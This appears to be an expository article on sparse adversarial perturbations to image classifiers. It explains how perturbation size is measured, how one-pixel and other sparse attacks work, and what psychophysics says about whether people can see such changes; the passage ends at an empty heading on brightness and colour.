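# The visibility of sparse adversarial perturbations to people

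## Sparse changes to an image and how their size is counted

A sparse adversarial perturbation is a change to only a few pixels of a digital image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "truck", to a picture. The changed pixels usually differ greatly from their original colours. Dense perturbations, which researchers have studied more, alter all or nearly all pixels, each by a small amount. Researchers have described both kinds as imperceptible to people, dense perturbations because each change is small and sparse ones because the changes are few. The second reason is a different claim about human vision and needs its own evidence.

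### What makes an image adversarial

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one number per pixel, for brightness, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers mostly rescale them to between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is a research collection of photographs in ten categories, such as cats and ships. Each photograph measures 32 by 32 pixels, so it has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values. A neural network computes one score per category from these values. The last step, the softmax, converts the scores into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the category with the largest number becomes the label.

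A change to a picture can make a classifier score a wrong category above the right one, even when a person has no doubt what the picture shows. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that in early work on some image collections, including the large photo collection ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

The usual definition has three conditions, which Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, write out formally. Let F be the classifier, x an original image with the correct label c, and x̂ the altered image. Then x̂ is an adversarial example if

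F(x) = c, F(x̂) ≠ c and D(x, x̂) ≤ ε,

where D is a distance between images and ε (epsilon) is a threshold. In words, the classifier labels the original correctly, it labels the altered image differently, and the two images lie close together.

Without the distance condition, anyone could replace a photograph of a dog with a photograph of a cat and satisfy the other two conditions. The threshold is meant to exclude such cases, so that the old label remains right and the new label is an error. But D and ε only stand in for a human judgement of similarity, and the definition works only to the extent that they match that judgement.

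Some attacks fix the maximum size of the change in advance, for instance at 24 pixels, and search for any change within that limit that causes an error. Others search for the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also distinguish targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label.

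### Four measures of size

Write δ (delta) for the list of differences between the altered image and the original, with one entry δᵢ for each of the n colour values. The common distances all come from this list:

- L0 size: the number of entries δᵢ that differ from zero.
- L1 size: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|, the total amount of change.
- L2 size: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
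- L∞ (L-infinity) size: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|, that is, the greatest change to any single value.

L1, L2 and L∞ all come from the formula (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1, 2, or growing without limit. The larger p is, the more the biggest entries dominate the result. As p approaches zero, each non-zero |δᵢ|ᵖ approaches 1, so the sum approaches the number of non-zero entries, which explains the name L0. The definition of L0 omits the outer exponent 1/p because it is undefined at p = 0.

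Strictly speaking, L0 is not a norm, the mathematical term for a measure of length. Doubling every entry of δ must double its norm, but it leaves the number of non-zero entries unchanged. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls L0 a "(pseudo) norm". L0 does meet the other requirements, since the size is zero only when the image is unchanged, and the count for two changes combined never exceeds the sum of their separate counts. Because L0 does not scale with the size of a change, a pixel that goes from black to white adds as much to a count of changed pixels as one that brightens by one level in 255.

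The size of a change to a colour image also depends on whether one counts changed pixels or changed colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs. Croce and Hein (2019) follow the same rule in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Cinà and colleagues instead let their attack alter each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image separately, and count the values that change. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers both units, as well as groups.

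A change to k pixels alters between k and 3k colour values, so "L0 = 24" without a unit is ambiguous by up to a factor of three. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) treat a limit on pixels and a limit on colour values as different threat models that should not be compared directly, and their results show why. They attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier trained to resist changes of small L2 size. It mislabelled 85.7% of the test images when the attack could alter 24 pixels and 63.4% when it could alter 24 colour values. For a classifier trained to resist changes of small L1 size, the figures were 81.0% and 38.3%.

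### The same two changes under each measure

A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 colour values, each between 0 and 1. A sparse change might turn three black pixels white, which moves nine of those values by 1 each. A dense change might move every value up or down by 0.03, which is about 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Measure | Sparse change | Dense change | Smaller by this measure |
|---|---|---|---|
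| L0, in pixels | 3 | 1,024 | sparse |
| L0, in colour values | 9 | 3,072 | sparse |
| L1 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 3,072 × 0.03 = 92.16 | sparse |
| L2 | √9 = 3 | 0.03 × √3,072 ≈ 1.66 | dense |
| L∞ | 1 | 0.03 | dense |

The sparse change is smaller than the dense one by both counts and by L1, but larger by L2 and L∞. Its L∞ size is the largest that any change can have. L2 gives so much weight to large individual changes that a single pixel going from black to white (√3 ≈ 1.73) has a larger L2 size than the entire dense change. The L2 ranking is also easy to reverse. If the three pixels go from black only to mid-grey, the L2 size of the sparse change drops to 1.5, which is smaller than that of the dense change, while its L0 size stays the same.

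The choice of scale affects every measure except the count. An L∞ size of 1 on the 0-to-1 scale is 255 on the 0-to-255 scale, so *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing classifiers, divides all values by the permitted range before it computes a distance. None of the four measures reflects where the changed pixels lie, what surrounds them or how large the picture appears on a screen.

### How sparse attacks developed

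Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and trained parameters, and can therefore compute gradients, which measure how fast each score would rise or fall if a given colour value changed slightly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the output, which may be all the scores or only the label.

The saliency-map attack was among the first sparse attacks, and it was white-box. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, calculated how each input value influences each output, then used the result to find and alter the most useful pixels. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in 97.10% of cases and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.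 Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, attacked networks without access to their internals. They picked a single pixel at random and changed it strongly, and on small images a few tries were often enough. On larger images they changed a random set of around 50 pixels. This crude version could push pixels outside the expected range of values, which they fixed by choosing the pixels through a step-by-step local search.

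The best-known attack of this type changes exactly one pixel. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, described each candidate change by five numbers, two for position and three for colour, and improved a population of 400 candidates by differential evolution. In each of up to 100 rounds, the method generates 400 new candidates from the old ones, and each replaces its parent if it serves the attack better. On the original CIFAR-10 test images, one pixel was enough to change the label in 22.6% to 35.2% of cases, depending on the network. The much higher figure in the abstract, 68.36%, comes from a version of the test set distributed by the data-science competition site Kaggle. That version includes blurred, rotated and clipped images and some that already contain random bad pixels.

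Much of the later work aimed to make attacks faster and more reliable. Finding the smallest set of pixels that causes an error is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. *SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) therefore minimises the L1 size, which is easier to handle and tends to produce changes with few non-zero entries. Croce and Hein's black-box CornerSearch tries every pixel at each of eight extreme colours, then samples combinations, favouring the single-pixel changes that moved the scores most. Sparse-RS, also black-box, starts from a random set of pixels, swaps some for others, and keeps a swap only if it brings the classifier closer to an error. When it changed 50 of 50,176 pixels, about 0.1% of the picture, one standard network misclassified 98.2% of the ImageNet test images. *SegPAR* (2026) explains that sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD),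 a white-box attack, splits the perturbation into a mask of locations and a set of values, and adjusts both by gradient.

Neither sPGD nor Sparse-RS is reliably stronger than the other. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), the current standard evaluation is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble that combines two variants of sPGD with Sparse-RS and counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds. Results on two classifiers trained against sPGD show why both methods are needed. Under sPGD, 75% to 84% of the images kept their correct labels, compared with 35% to 61% under Sparse-RS. On one ImageNet model, sPGD was the stronger attack. The same paper introduces a single attack that uses the gradient to propose changes and, like Sparse-RS, accepts only changes that actually improve the attack. It was significantly stronger than the ensemble in 8 of 18 settings.

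### Salt-and-pepper noise

Isolated wrong pixels were a familiar defect of digital images long before people made them on purpose. Transmission errors, defective sensor elements and faulty memory cells can set single pixels to extreme values, making the picture look sprinkled with salt and pepper. In a colour image, the specks can be coloured as well as light or dark. The usual remedy is a median filter, which removes lone extreme values by replacing each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

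In their basic forms, CornerSearch and Sparse-RS set the red, green and blue values of each changed pixel to either 0 or 1, which leaves eight possible colours: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. A faulty sensor corrupts pixels without regard to the classifier, whereas these attacks search for the positions and colours that change its scores. A viewer who knows nothing about the classifier has no obvious way to tell the results apart. Papernot and colleagues wrote of adding "speckles" to a digit, and Croce and Hein liken their basic attack to a test for failed pixels or dirt on a windshield.

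### What the count was for

Su and colleagues explain most directly why such specks might escape notice. To their knowledge, no earlier attack could guarantee a completely imperceptible change, and they thought modifying as few pixels as possible was a direct way to reduce this problem. So they limited the number of pixels changed but not the strength of each change. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes their one-pixel attack as a way to avoid the problem of measuring perceptibility.

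Other researchers made weaker or different claims about L0. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, wrote that no distance metric matches human similarity judgements perfectly and declined to say which comes closest. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues call sparse perturbations visible and claim only that they leave the content of the image intact. A viewer may overlook the changed pixels, notice them but think nothing of them, or find them odd and still name the object correctly. Changing only a few pixels might favour any of these outcomes. Which of them did researchers expect a small L0 size to guarantee?

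## What "imperceptible" can mean

An adversarial example is usually defined as an altered image that is similar to the original, but Sharif and colleagues note that "similar" is ambiguous. Two images may be similar because both contain the colour blue, or because people cannot tell them apart in an ABX test, where a person looks at images A and B and then says which one X matches. Sharif and colleagues believe that earlier researchers meant visual similarity. Even that does not specify which comparison people should make, or which question they should answer, to determine whether a change is imperceptible.

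### Four claims and the tasks that test them

Someone who calls a sparse perturbation imperceptible may be making any of four claims:

- Indistinguishable: people cannot tell the altered image from the original even when they can compare the two. The experimenter shows the original, labelled as such, next to an exact copy and the altered version, and viewers try to pick the altered one. The claim holds if they succeed no more often than by guessing, which is half the time.
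- Undetectable alone: people who see only the altered image cannot say that it contains a change. The experimenter mixes altered and unaltered images, shows them one at a time and asks about each. The claim holds if viewers answer "altered" equally often for both kinds.
- Dismissed: people see the change but put it down to dust, compression or a faulty pixel. Here the experimenter must not mention alterations. Viewers do an ordinary job, such as approving photographs for a website, and afterwards say what they noticed. The claim holds if they approve the image and also mention the specks.
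- Label-preserving: people still name the same object. One group names what the originals show and another group names what the altered images show. The claim holds if their answers agree.

Sharif and colleagues used the naming task. They doubted that people could give useful answers to a direct question about similarity, since images can be similar in so many ways. They also acknowledged that naming is only a proxy, and that for some attacks what matters is whether the altered input is inconspicuous, as when a disguised traveller wants to get past airport staff. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, add that people notice small changes in a normal-sized picture well before they would give it a different name.

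The closest published distinctions come from Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), who sort attacks by what the attacker may submit in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. An "indistinguishable perturbation" must escape human detection completely, and they chose the word to emphasise the comparison with the starting image. A "content-preserving perturbation" may be as visible as the attacker likes, as long as a picture of a particular person still clearly shows that person. A "non-suspicious input" only has to look real to a person, and the attacker can make it from scratch. This last category includes both images in which nobody sees a change and images in which people see specks but think nothing of them. The difference matters for sparse perturbations because single-pixel faults also occur in ordinary pictures, which gives viewers an innocent explanation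 for the specks.

### Which claims follow from which

If an altered image is indistinguishable from the original, the change is also undetectable when people see the altered image alone. Anyone who could spot the change that way could also spot it with the original at hand, by ignoring the original. An indistinguishable change is also label-preserving, because if people named the two images differently, they could use the names to tell the images apart. Sharif and colleagues use the same reasoning when they conclude that two images are definitely dissimilar if separate groups disagree about the contents, but only likely to be similar if the groups agree. Both implications assume the same screen, viewing distance and time per image.

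No other implication holds. Five invented examples are enough to refute the remaining ten:

| Change | Claims that hold | Claims that fail |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel becomes brighter by one level in 255, and nobody sees it | indistinguishable, undetectable alone, label-preserving | dismissed |
| One pixel in a hedge goes from one leaf green to another | undetectable alone, label-preserving | indistinguishable |
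| A white speck appears on a plain wall, and people take it for dust; all the unaltered photographs are clean | dismissed, label-preserving | indistinguishable, undetectable alone |
| Paper-coloured pixels replace the tail of a printed Q, which now reads as O | undetectable alone | indistinguishable, dismissed, label-preserving |
| Coloured specks cover the tail of the Q; people blame the scanner and read O | dismissed | indistinguishable, label-preserving |

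People must see a change before they can dismiss it, so an indistinguishable change cannot also be a dismissed one. A change can, however, be both dismissed and undetectable alone. In a set of old scans full of dust, a viewer may see the extra speck clearly and still not know which scans someone has altered. Whether a change is detectable alone therefore depends partly on the unaltered images in the test.

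### Just-noticeable differences

Over some range of magnitudes, the same viewer notices a change on one occasion and misses it on another. The just-noticeable difference, or JND, is a chosen point within that range. Sen and colleagues first define it for an ideal observer, who sees no difference below a certain distance from the original and always sees one at or above it. For real viewers, it has to be defined in terms of probability. In their introduction to psychophysics, the measurement of perception, Kalloniatis and Luu give the common convention that the threshold is the point where a viewer detects half of the stimuli.

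The quickest way to find a threshold is to let viewers adjust the change. In an experiment by Sen and colleagues, participants pressed an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step and submitted the picture when it looked just noticeably different. Kalloniatis and Luu consider this method useful for a first estimate but prone to two errors. Some people keep pressing out of habit after they have seen the change, and others expect it and report it too early. Varying the starting strength reduces the second error, but Sen and colleagues started every trial with the unaltered picture.

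Measuring a JND also requires varying some quantity. For a sparse perturbation, an experimenter can fix the locations and raise the magnitude, as Sen and colleagues did, or fix the magnitude and add pixels. Only the second method gives a threshold for L0 size, and that threshold would apply only to the magnitude chosen.

### Forced choice, yes/no and d-prime

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the viewer sees two images and must pick the altered one, even if that means guessing. Guessing gives 50% correct, so researchers usually set the threshold at 75%, halfway between chance and a perfect score. With four alternatives, it is 62.5%. In a yes/no task, the viewer sees one image and says whether it has been altered. *Are you sure?*, an experiment on visual detection, explains that yes/no thresholds are generally higher because viewers don't have to guess. People who say they see no difference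 may still pick the right image well over half the time when they have to choose.

An "I can't tell" option changes what an experiment measures. *IAP* (2025), which introduces an attack confined to one region of the picture, reports a test in which 28 participants saw pairs of clean and altered images. They could answer that the left image was altered, the right one, both or neither. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, compared with 94.5% for an older attack. Guessing between left and right would have produced about 50%, so the figure is this low only because participants did not have to choose one image. It is good evidence that they did not find the changes obvious, but it does not establish that the images were indistinguishable. The images were also unlabelled, so a participant who saw that two images differed may not have known which was the original.

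Yes/no answers have a different weakness, which is that they depend on how willing a person is to say yes. Signal detection theory deals with this by separating sensitivity from willingness. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain, each image gives the viewer some amount of evidence for a change, and random variation affects this evidence for altered and unaltered images alike. The viewer says yes when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion. A yes to an altered image is a hit, and a yes to an unaltered one is a false alarm. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of image:

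d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0, z(84%) ≈ 0.99 and z(16%) ≈ −0.99. Suppose four people each judge 100 altered and 100 unaltered images:

| Viewer | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50 | 16 | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 69 | 31 | 0.99 |
| Eager | 84 | 50 | 0.99 |
| Says yes to almost everything | 84 | 84 | 0 |

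The cautious, neutral and eager viewers are equally good at telling altered images from unaltered ones, although their hit rates range from 50% to 84%. The last viewer has as many hits as the eager one but cannot tell the images apart. A detection rate for altered images therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, and a study that shows people only altered images cannot measure that rate. Only the claim that a change is undetectable amounts to d′ = 0. Under the standard assumptions of the theory, d′ = 1 corresponds to about 76% correct in a two-way forced choice, close to the usual threshold.

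The mix of images matters too. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people each judged 50 images, one at a time. The images were ten pictures in five versions each, one unaltered and four with dense perturbations of increasing strength. Anyone who always answered "altered" would have been right 80% of the time, with a d′ of zero. Participants also saw each picture five times, so they could compare versions from memory, which is easier than judging a picture they have not seen before. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a procedure for testing whether altered images look real, uses 50 altered and 50 unaltered images drawn at random, so a viewer won't necessarily see both versions of a picture. Viewers rate each image on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", and six more images serve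 as attention checks.

### Why the same change has different thresholds

Display size and viewing distance determine how large a pixel is to the eye. The usual measure is pixels per degree of the viewer's field of view. When displayed 8 centimetres wide and seen from 60 centimetres, a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 photograph has about 4 pixels per degree, and an image 299 pixels wide has about 39. From 2 metres, the larger image has about 130. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2024) used a sliding display to measure the finest patterns people can see in the centre of their vision. The limit was 94 pixels per degree for black and white, 89 for red and green, and 53 for yellow and violet. These limits apply to patterns, and an isolated high-contrast dot can be visible even when it is smaller, as stars are. A pixel that is a conspicuous square in an enlarged thumbnail may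 be faint or invisible in a photograph across the room. Sharif and colleagues showed their thumbnails at one, two and four times the original size, so a single changed pixel would have covered 1, 4 or 16 pixels of the screen.

Viewing time affects what people look at and how alert they stay. A viewer with one second may never look at the part of the picture with the speck. Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial changes can fool people too when their time is limited, so even the label people give a picture can depend on viewing time. Skinner and Giesbrecht describe how people watching for rare targets miss more of them as a session goes on, in one task within three minutes. Fewer hits may mean that people see less or that they have become more reluctant to say yes, and only the false alarm rate can distinguish the two.

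Instructions mostly affect the criterion. A person told to report anything remotely odd will say yes more often than one told to be certain, even if their eyesight is the same. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) therefore define the threshold as the strength at which d′ = 1 in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, and illustrate the problem with false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%. By the formula above, viewers with these rates and a d′ of 1 would say yes to about 17%, 39% and 77% of the altered images. If a researcher defined the JND as 50% "yes" answers, the change would count as visible only to the viewer with the most false alarms. Instructions also tell people what to look for. Someone who has just learned that some of the pictures contain planted pixels will no longer mistake a speck for dust, so of the four claims, the claim that viewers dismiss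 the change is the easiest to spoil by asking about it.

Seeing the original helps viewers most when the changes blend in, and how the two images are shown also matters. According to *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025), viewers rely on short-term memory when the images appear one after the other with a grey screen in between, and on rapid eye movements when the images are side by side. Small changes are easier to detect when both images appear in the same place. The most demanding comparison is the flicker test, which *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes. Viewers see the steady original beside an image that alternates between the original and a compressed version, often eight times a second, and try to pick the one that does not flicker. If only one pixel had changed,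 only that pixel would blink. Under the international standard for this test, a compressed image is "visually lossless" if viewers cannot pick out the steady image. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) quotes an earlier assessment that the method suits people who want to rule out visible faults in any situation, because it also exposes differences that nobody would notice without a reference.

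Participants in Sen and colleagues' study remembered the original image and could go back to see it again. The study's thresholds therefore concern whether people can tell a changed image from the original. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a person checking images before a classifier uses them may have no original to compare them with.

### Four hard cases

If one pixel of clear blue sky is turned white in a photograph about 300 pixels wide, most people comparing it with the original on a desktop screen would probably find the change. So would people searching for altered photographs among clean ones. People who had not been warned might well take the pixel for dust, a defective sensor element or a distant bird, and they would still call the picture a landscape. The change is then dismissed and label-preserving, but it fails the other two claims. Innocent explanations become less plausible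 as specks accumulate, especially if they are in the pure reds, greens and magentas that some sparse attacks use. A dozen of those would still leave the landscape recognisable, but few people would take them for birds.

The same white pixel in a picture of gravel is harder to see among pale stones and bright glints. This effect is called masking, the reduced visibility of a change where the surrounding image already varies strongly. A viewer who sees only the altered picture would probably notice nothing, so the change is undetectable alone. Whether it is also indistinguishable from the original depends on how the two are compared. Side by side, people might search for minutes and give up, but in a flicker test they would see the pixel. A researcher who says that people could not see the difference "even next to the original" therefore also needs to report how the images were compared.

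A red pixel on a face is harder to classify. People look closely at faces, and Sen and colleagues found that participants noticed changes around a cat's eyes at a smaller magnitude than the same number of scattered changes. But a viewer who sees a red dot on a cheek may take it for a pimple or a drop of blood, which would be part of the scene, rather than for dust or a compression artifact. Everyone can see such a change, yet it can be undetectable as an alteration when the image is shown alone. The same dot on the white of an eye or on a front tooth has fewer natural explanations, and a friend of the person might find it odd anywhere on the face, though all of these viewers would still recognise the person's face.

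In the last case, a few ink-coloured pixels close the open left side of a handwritten 3, and people read it as 8. Sharif and colleagues made changes of this kind by hand, altering about 4.5% of the pixels on average, or some 35 of 784, until people almost always misread the digits. Someone who sees only the new digit has no reason to suspect a change, because it looks like an ordinary 8, but the difference is obvious beside the original. The change does not preserve the label, so a classifier that answers "8" agrees with human readers. The formal definition still counts that answer as an error, because the original was a 3 and the L0 size of the change is small.

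## Why changing the fewest pixels makes each change easy to see

A white pixel in a blue sky is easy to see because it differs so much from its neighbours. Attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels tend to produce differences this large.

### Trading pixels for magnitude

Consider a classifier for grey images that computes one score, the lead of the right category over its closest rival. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that all the weights have the same size w, and that the lead starts at m, the margin. Moving one pixel by Δ in the harmful direction lowers the lead by wΔ, and moving k pixels lowers it by kwΔ. To wipe out the lead, an attacker needs

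k = m / (wΔ)

pixels, rounded up. The table uses m = 1 and w = 0.4.

| Change per pixel (Δ) | In levels out of 255 | Pixels needed | L1 size | L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 64 | 10 | 2.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 50 | 2.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.16 |

The total change is always m/w = 2.5, so halving the change to each pixel doubles the number of pixels that must change. No pixel can change by more than 1, so changing two pixels gives at most 2 of the required 2.5. The sparsest successful attack therefore changes three pixels by about 0.83 each. An attacker who cares only about L0 size will choose this attack, although it has the largest individual changes.

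With unequal weights, smaller changes require even more pixels. Suppose one pixel has a weight of 2 and all the others still have 0.4. At Δ = 0.5, changing the heavy pixel alone removes the whole lead. At Δ = 0.25, it removes half, and removing the other half takes five ordinary pixels at 0.1 each, so halving the magnitude raises the count from one pixel to six.

How far each pixel can change also matters, since a pixel at 0.9 can brighten by only 0.1. The SparseFool attack, as Modas and colleagues describe it, handles this limit by changing one colour value at a time. It picks the value with the largest weight and moves it as far as necessary to remove the lead. If the value reaches the end of its range first, it stays there and the method moves on to the next-largest weight, so every changed value except the last ends up at an extreme. Suppose the lead is 1 and the three largest weights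 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, with room to move by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9. The first value moves by 0.7 and removes 0.56 of the lead, the second moves by 0.5 and removes 0.30, and the third has to move by only 0.28 to remove the rest.

Modas and colleagues first tried a version of their attack that ignored the permitted range of pixel values. On ImageNet photographs, it fooled a standard network almost every time and changed just 0.037% of the pixels on average. When they clipped the values to the permitted range, the success rate dropped to 13%. SparseFool, which respects the range throughout, fooled the same network every time but typically changed 0.18% of the pixels, about five times as many. The first version could change so few pixels only because it used values brighter than white or darker than black.

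The σ-zero attack, by Cinà and colleagues, favours large changes more directly. In each round, it resets to zero every change below a threshold, which starts at 0.3, or about 77 levels out of 255. The threshold rises while the altered image fools the classifier and falls while it doesn't. Small changes therefore tend to remain only if the attack fails without them.

### What carries over to deep networks

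For any classifier, raising the maximum change allowed per pixel can never increase the smallest number of pixels needed, because every altered image possible with a maximum of 0.05 is also possible with a maximum of 0.5. The exact relationship, in which halving the maximum doubles the number of pixels needed, is specific to linear scores.

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it varies with the image. Modas and colleagues rely on earlier findings that the boundary between two categories is nearly flat close to an ordinary image, which makes a linear score a good local approximation. Large changes can move the image out of that flat region, and one pass of their linear method often failed to make the network misclassify the image. Their full method, SparseFool, therefore recalculates the weights at the new image and repeats the procedure. Pixels also interact.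 Two altered neighbours may form an edge that moves the score more than the sum of their separate effects, or one may cancel the other.

The measured trade-off between the size and number of pixel changes can differ greatly from the linear formula's prediction. When Modas and colleagues varied the cap on each change, the number of changed pixels stayed almost constant once the cap exceeded about 25 levels. The formula would predict a tenfold drop between 25 and 255. They tested only 100 photographs on one network, and their method, SparseFool, does not find the true minimum number of pixels, so a better search might have needed fewer pixels at the higher caps. Still, their result suggests that allowing extreme pixel values sometimes reduces the number of changed pixels only slightly.

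### Capping the largest changes

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested on a larger scale whether attacks need big individual changes. They studied attacks with a limited L1 size, which restricts the total change but lets the attack concentrate it on a few colour values or spread it over many. Under the linear model with equal weights, the distribution would make no difference, because the lead always falls by w times the total change. With unequal weights, an attack that has to spread its changes must use some of them on colour values that affect the lead less.

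They ran three existing attacks on six ordinary classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and ImageNet, which gave 18 combinations. For each, they kept the L1 limit fixed and gradually tightened a cap on the change to any single colour value, from no cap down to 2 levels out of 255. The tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate was 32 levels or lower in all 18 cases. At these caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while the largest single change fell by 80%.

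The effective support measures how widely the changes spread. It is the squared L1 size divided by the squared L2 size. For k equal changes it is exactly k, so the five changes in the table above give 2.5² / 1.12² ≈ 5. Unlike L0, it gives little weight to tiny changes. The median effective support rose to about 2.8 times its original value. If all the changes had been equal before and after, cutting them to a fifth of their size would have required five times as many. The rise was smaller because the original perturbations mixed large and small changes, and the cap trimmed only the large ones.

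To check whether the capped attacks simply used less of their allowance, Shirian and colleagues reran the uncapped attack on the same images with exactly the total that the capped attack had used. The uncapped attack still used large changes where small ones would have worked. For one attack on an ImageNet classifier, the median largest change was 117 levels without the cap and 4 levels with it, and the effective support was 215 colour values without the cap and 1,770 with it.

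An attack has to apply the cap while it searches. When Shirian and colleagues did this, two attacks each succeeded on about 92% of CIFAR-10 images. Success fell to 47% for one and 4% for the other when they ran the attacks uncapped and trimmed the largest changes afterward. Trimming removes part of the total change, and the attack can't make up for it elsewhere. The same thing had happened to the version of SparseFool that ignored the permitted range.

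Classifiers trained to resist attacks gave mixed results. Two had been trained to resist small changes to every pixel, which may explain why one attack on them lost more than 5% of its success under every cap. Another attack on the same two models tolerated caps of 64 and 4 levels, but on the ImageNet model it had succeeded on only 6% of images without a cap, compared with 21% for the first attack.

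The percentages also depend on how well the uncapped attack searched. On one ImageNet classifier, an attack succeeded 78.75% of the time with a cap of 32 levels but only 63.5% of the time without one. Every capped solution is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search evidently missed many solutions.

These experiments limit L1 size and count colour values, so they do not measure how many more pixels an L0 attack would need under a cap. They show that an attacker rarely needs large changes to fool an ordinary classifier. Large changes occur because the attacker wants to keep the count low or because the search happens to produce them. Shirian and colleagues also found that two computed measures of image difference were lower with the caps, but they showed no images to people and do not claim that the changes were invisible.

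### How large a pixel looks

Vision scientists also describe how large a pixel looks as an angle in arcminutes, or sixtieths of a degree. For small objects, this angle is about 3,438 times the object's size divided by its distance. A pixel on a common desktop monitor is about 0.25 mm wide, so from 60 cm it covers 3,438 × 0.25 / 600 ≈ 1.4 arcminutes. If software enlarges a thumbnail tenfold, each original pixel becomes a 2.5 mm square that covers 14 arcminutes, almost half the width of the full moon.

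| Viewing situation | Width of one image pixel | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at 2 m, native size | 0.25 mm | 0.4 arcminutes |
| 224-pixel photograph printed 25 mm wide, at 40 cm | 0.11 mm | 1.0 arcminutes |
| Monitor at 60 cm, native size | 0.25 mm | 1.4 arcminutes |
| 32-pixel thumbnail printed 25 mm wide, at 40 cm | 0.78 mm | 6.7 arcminutes |
| Thumbnail enlarged tenfold on a monitor at 60 cm | 2.5 mm | 14 arcminutes |

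The eye adds up light over small areas. According to Ricco's law, a spot below a certain size becomes visible when its brightness above the background multiplied by its area reaches a fixed amount, so a spot with half the area needs twice the extra brightness. In *Spatial summation in the human fovea*, Tuten, Cooper and colleagues (2018) measured the largest spot size for which this law holds in the fovea, the central part of the retina with the sharpest vision. Four experienced observers reported whether they saw green spots 0.43 to 9.25 arcminutes wide, each shown for about an eighth of a second. With ordinary optics and natural eye movements, the law held for spots up to 2.95 arcminutes wide on average.

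Blur from the eye's optics doesn't by itself explain why only the total light matters for very small spots. When Tuten and colleagues corrected the blur and held the spot still on the retina, the size limit shrank only to 2.41 arcminutes, about five times the width of a light-sensitive cell. They conclude that nerve cells pool the signals from neighbouring light-sensitive cells.

A native-size pixel viewed from 60 cm is well within this limit. It covers about 2.1 square arcminutes of the 6.8 in the full summation area, so it needs about 3.3 times as much contrast to be seen as a spot that fills that area. If the viewer moves back to 2 metres, the pixel's angular area shrinks by a factor of 11, so it needs 11 times as much contrast.

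Enlarging a picture makes its changed pixels easier to see. Once a pixel is larger than the summation area, extra area still helps, but less. In the measurements with corrected optics, the total extra light needed beyond that point rose with area to the power 0.59. By those figures, making a picture four times as wide and four times as tall lowers the contrast needed to see one of its pixels to about a fifth. The measurements used brief flashes on a plain background, so they are only a rough guide to specks in photographs. Tuten and colleagues also note that the summation area depends on the brightness of the background, the colour of the spot and its distance from the fovea. In *castleCSF*, a model fitted to many sets of vision measurements, sensitivity also rises with size up to a critical area, for colour as well as brightness, although the paper notes that no single data set tests how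 size affects the detection of coloured patterns.

Ricco's law also affects how much an attacker gains by spreading a change. If the attacker changes two pixels by 0.25 each instead of one by 0.5, the result depends on how far apart they are. When the two are neighbours at native size, the eye adds them together and sees roughly the same total. When they are far apart, each has to be visible on its own with about half the contrast. Splitting a large change hides it only if the parts are scattered. Many faint specks might still be visible together as grain. Sen and colleagues tested scattered pixels on people directly.

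### Brightness and colour

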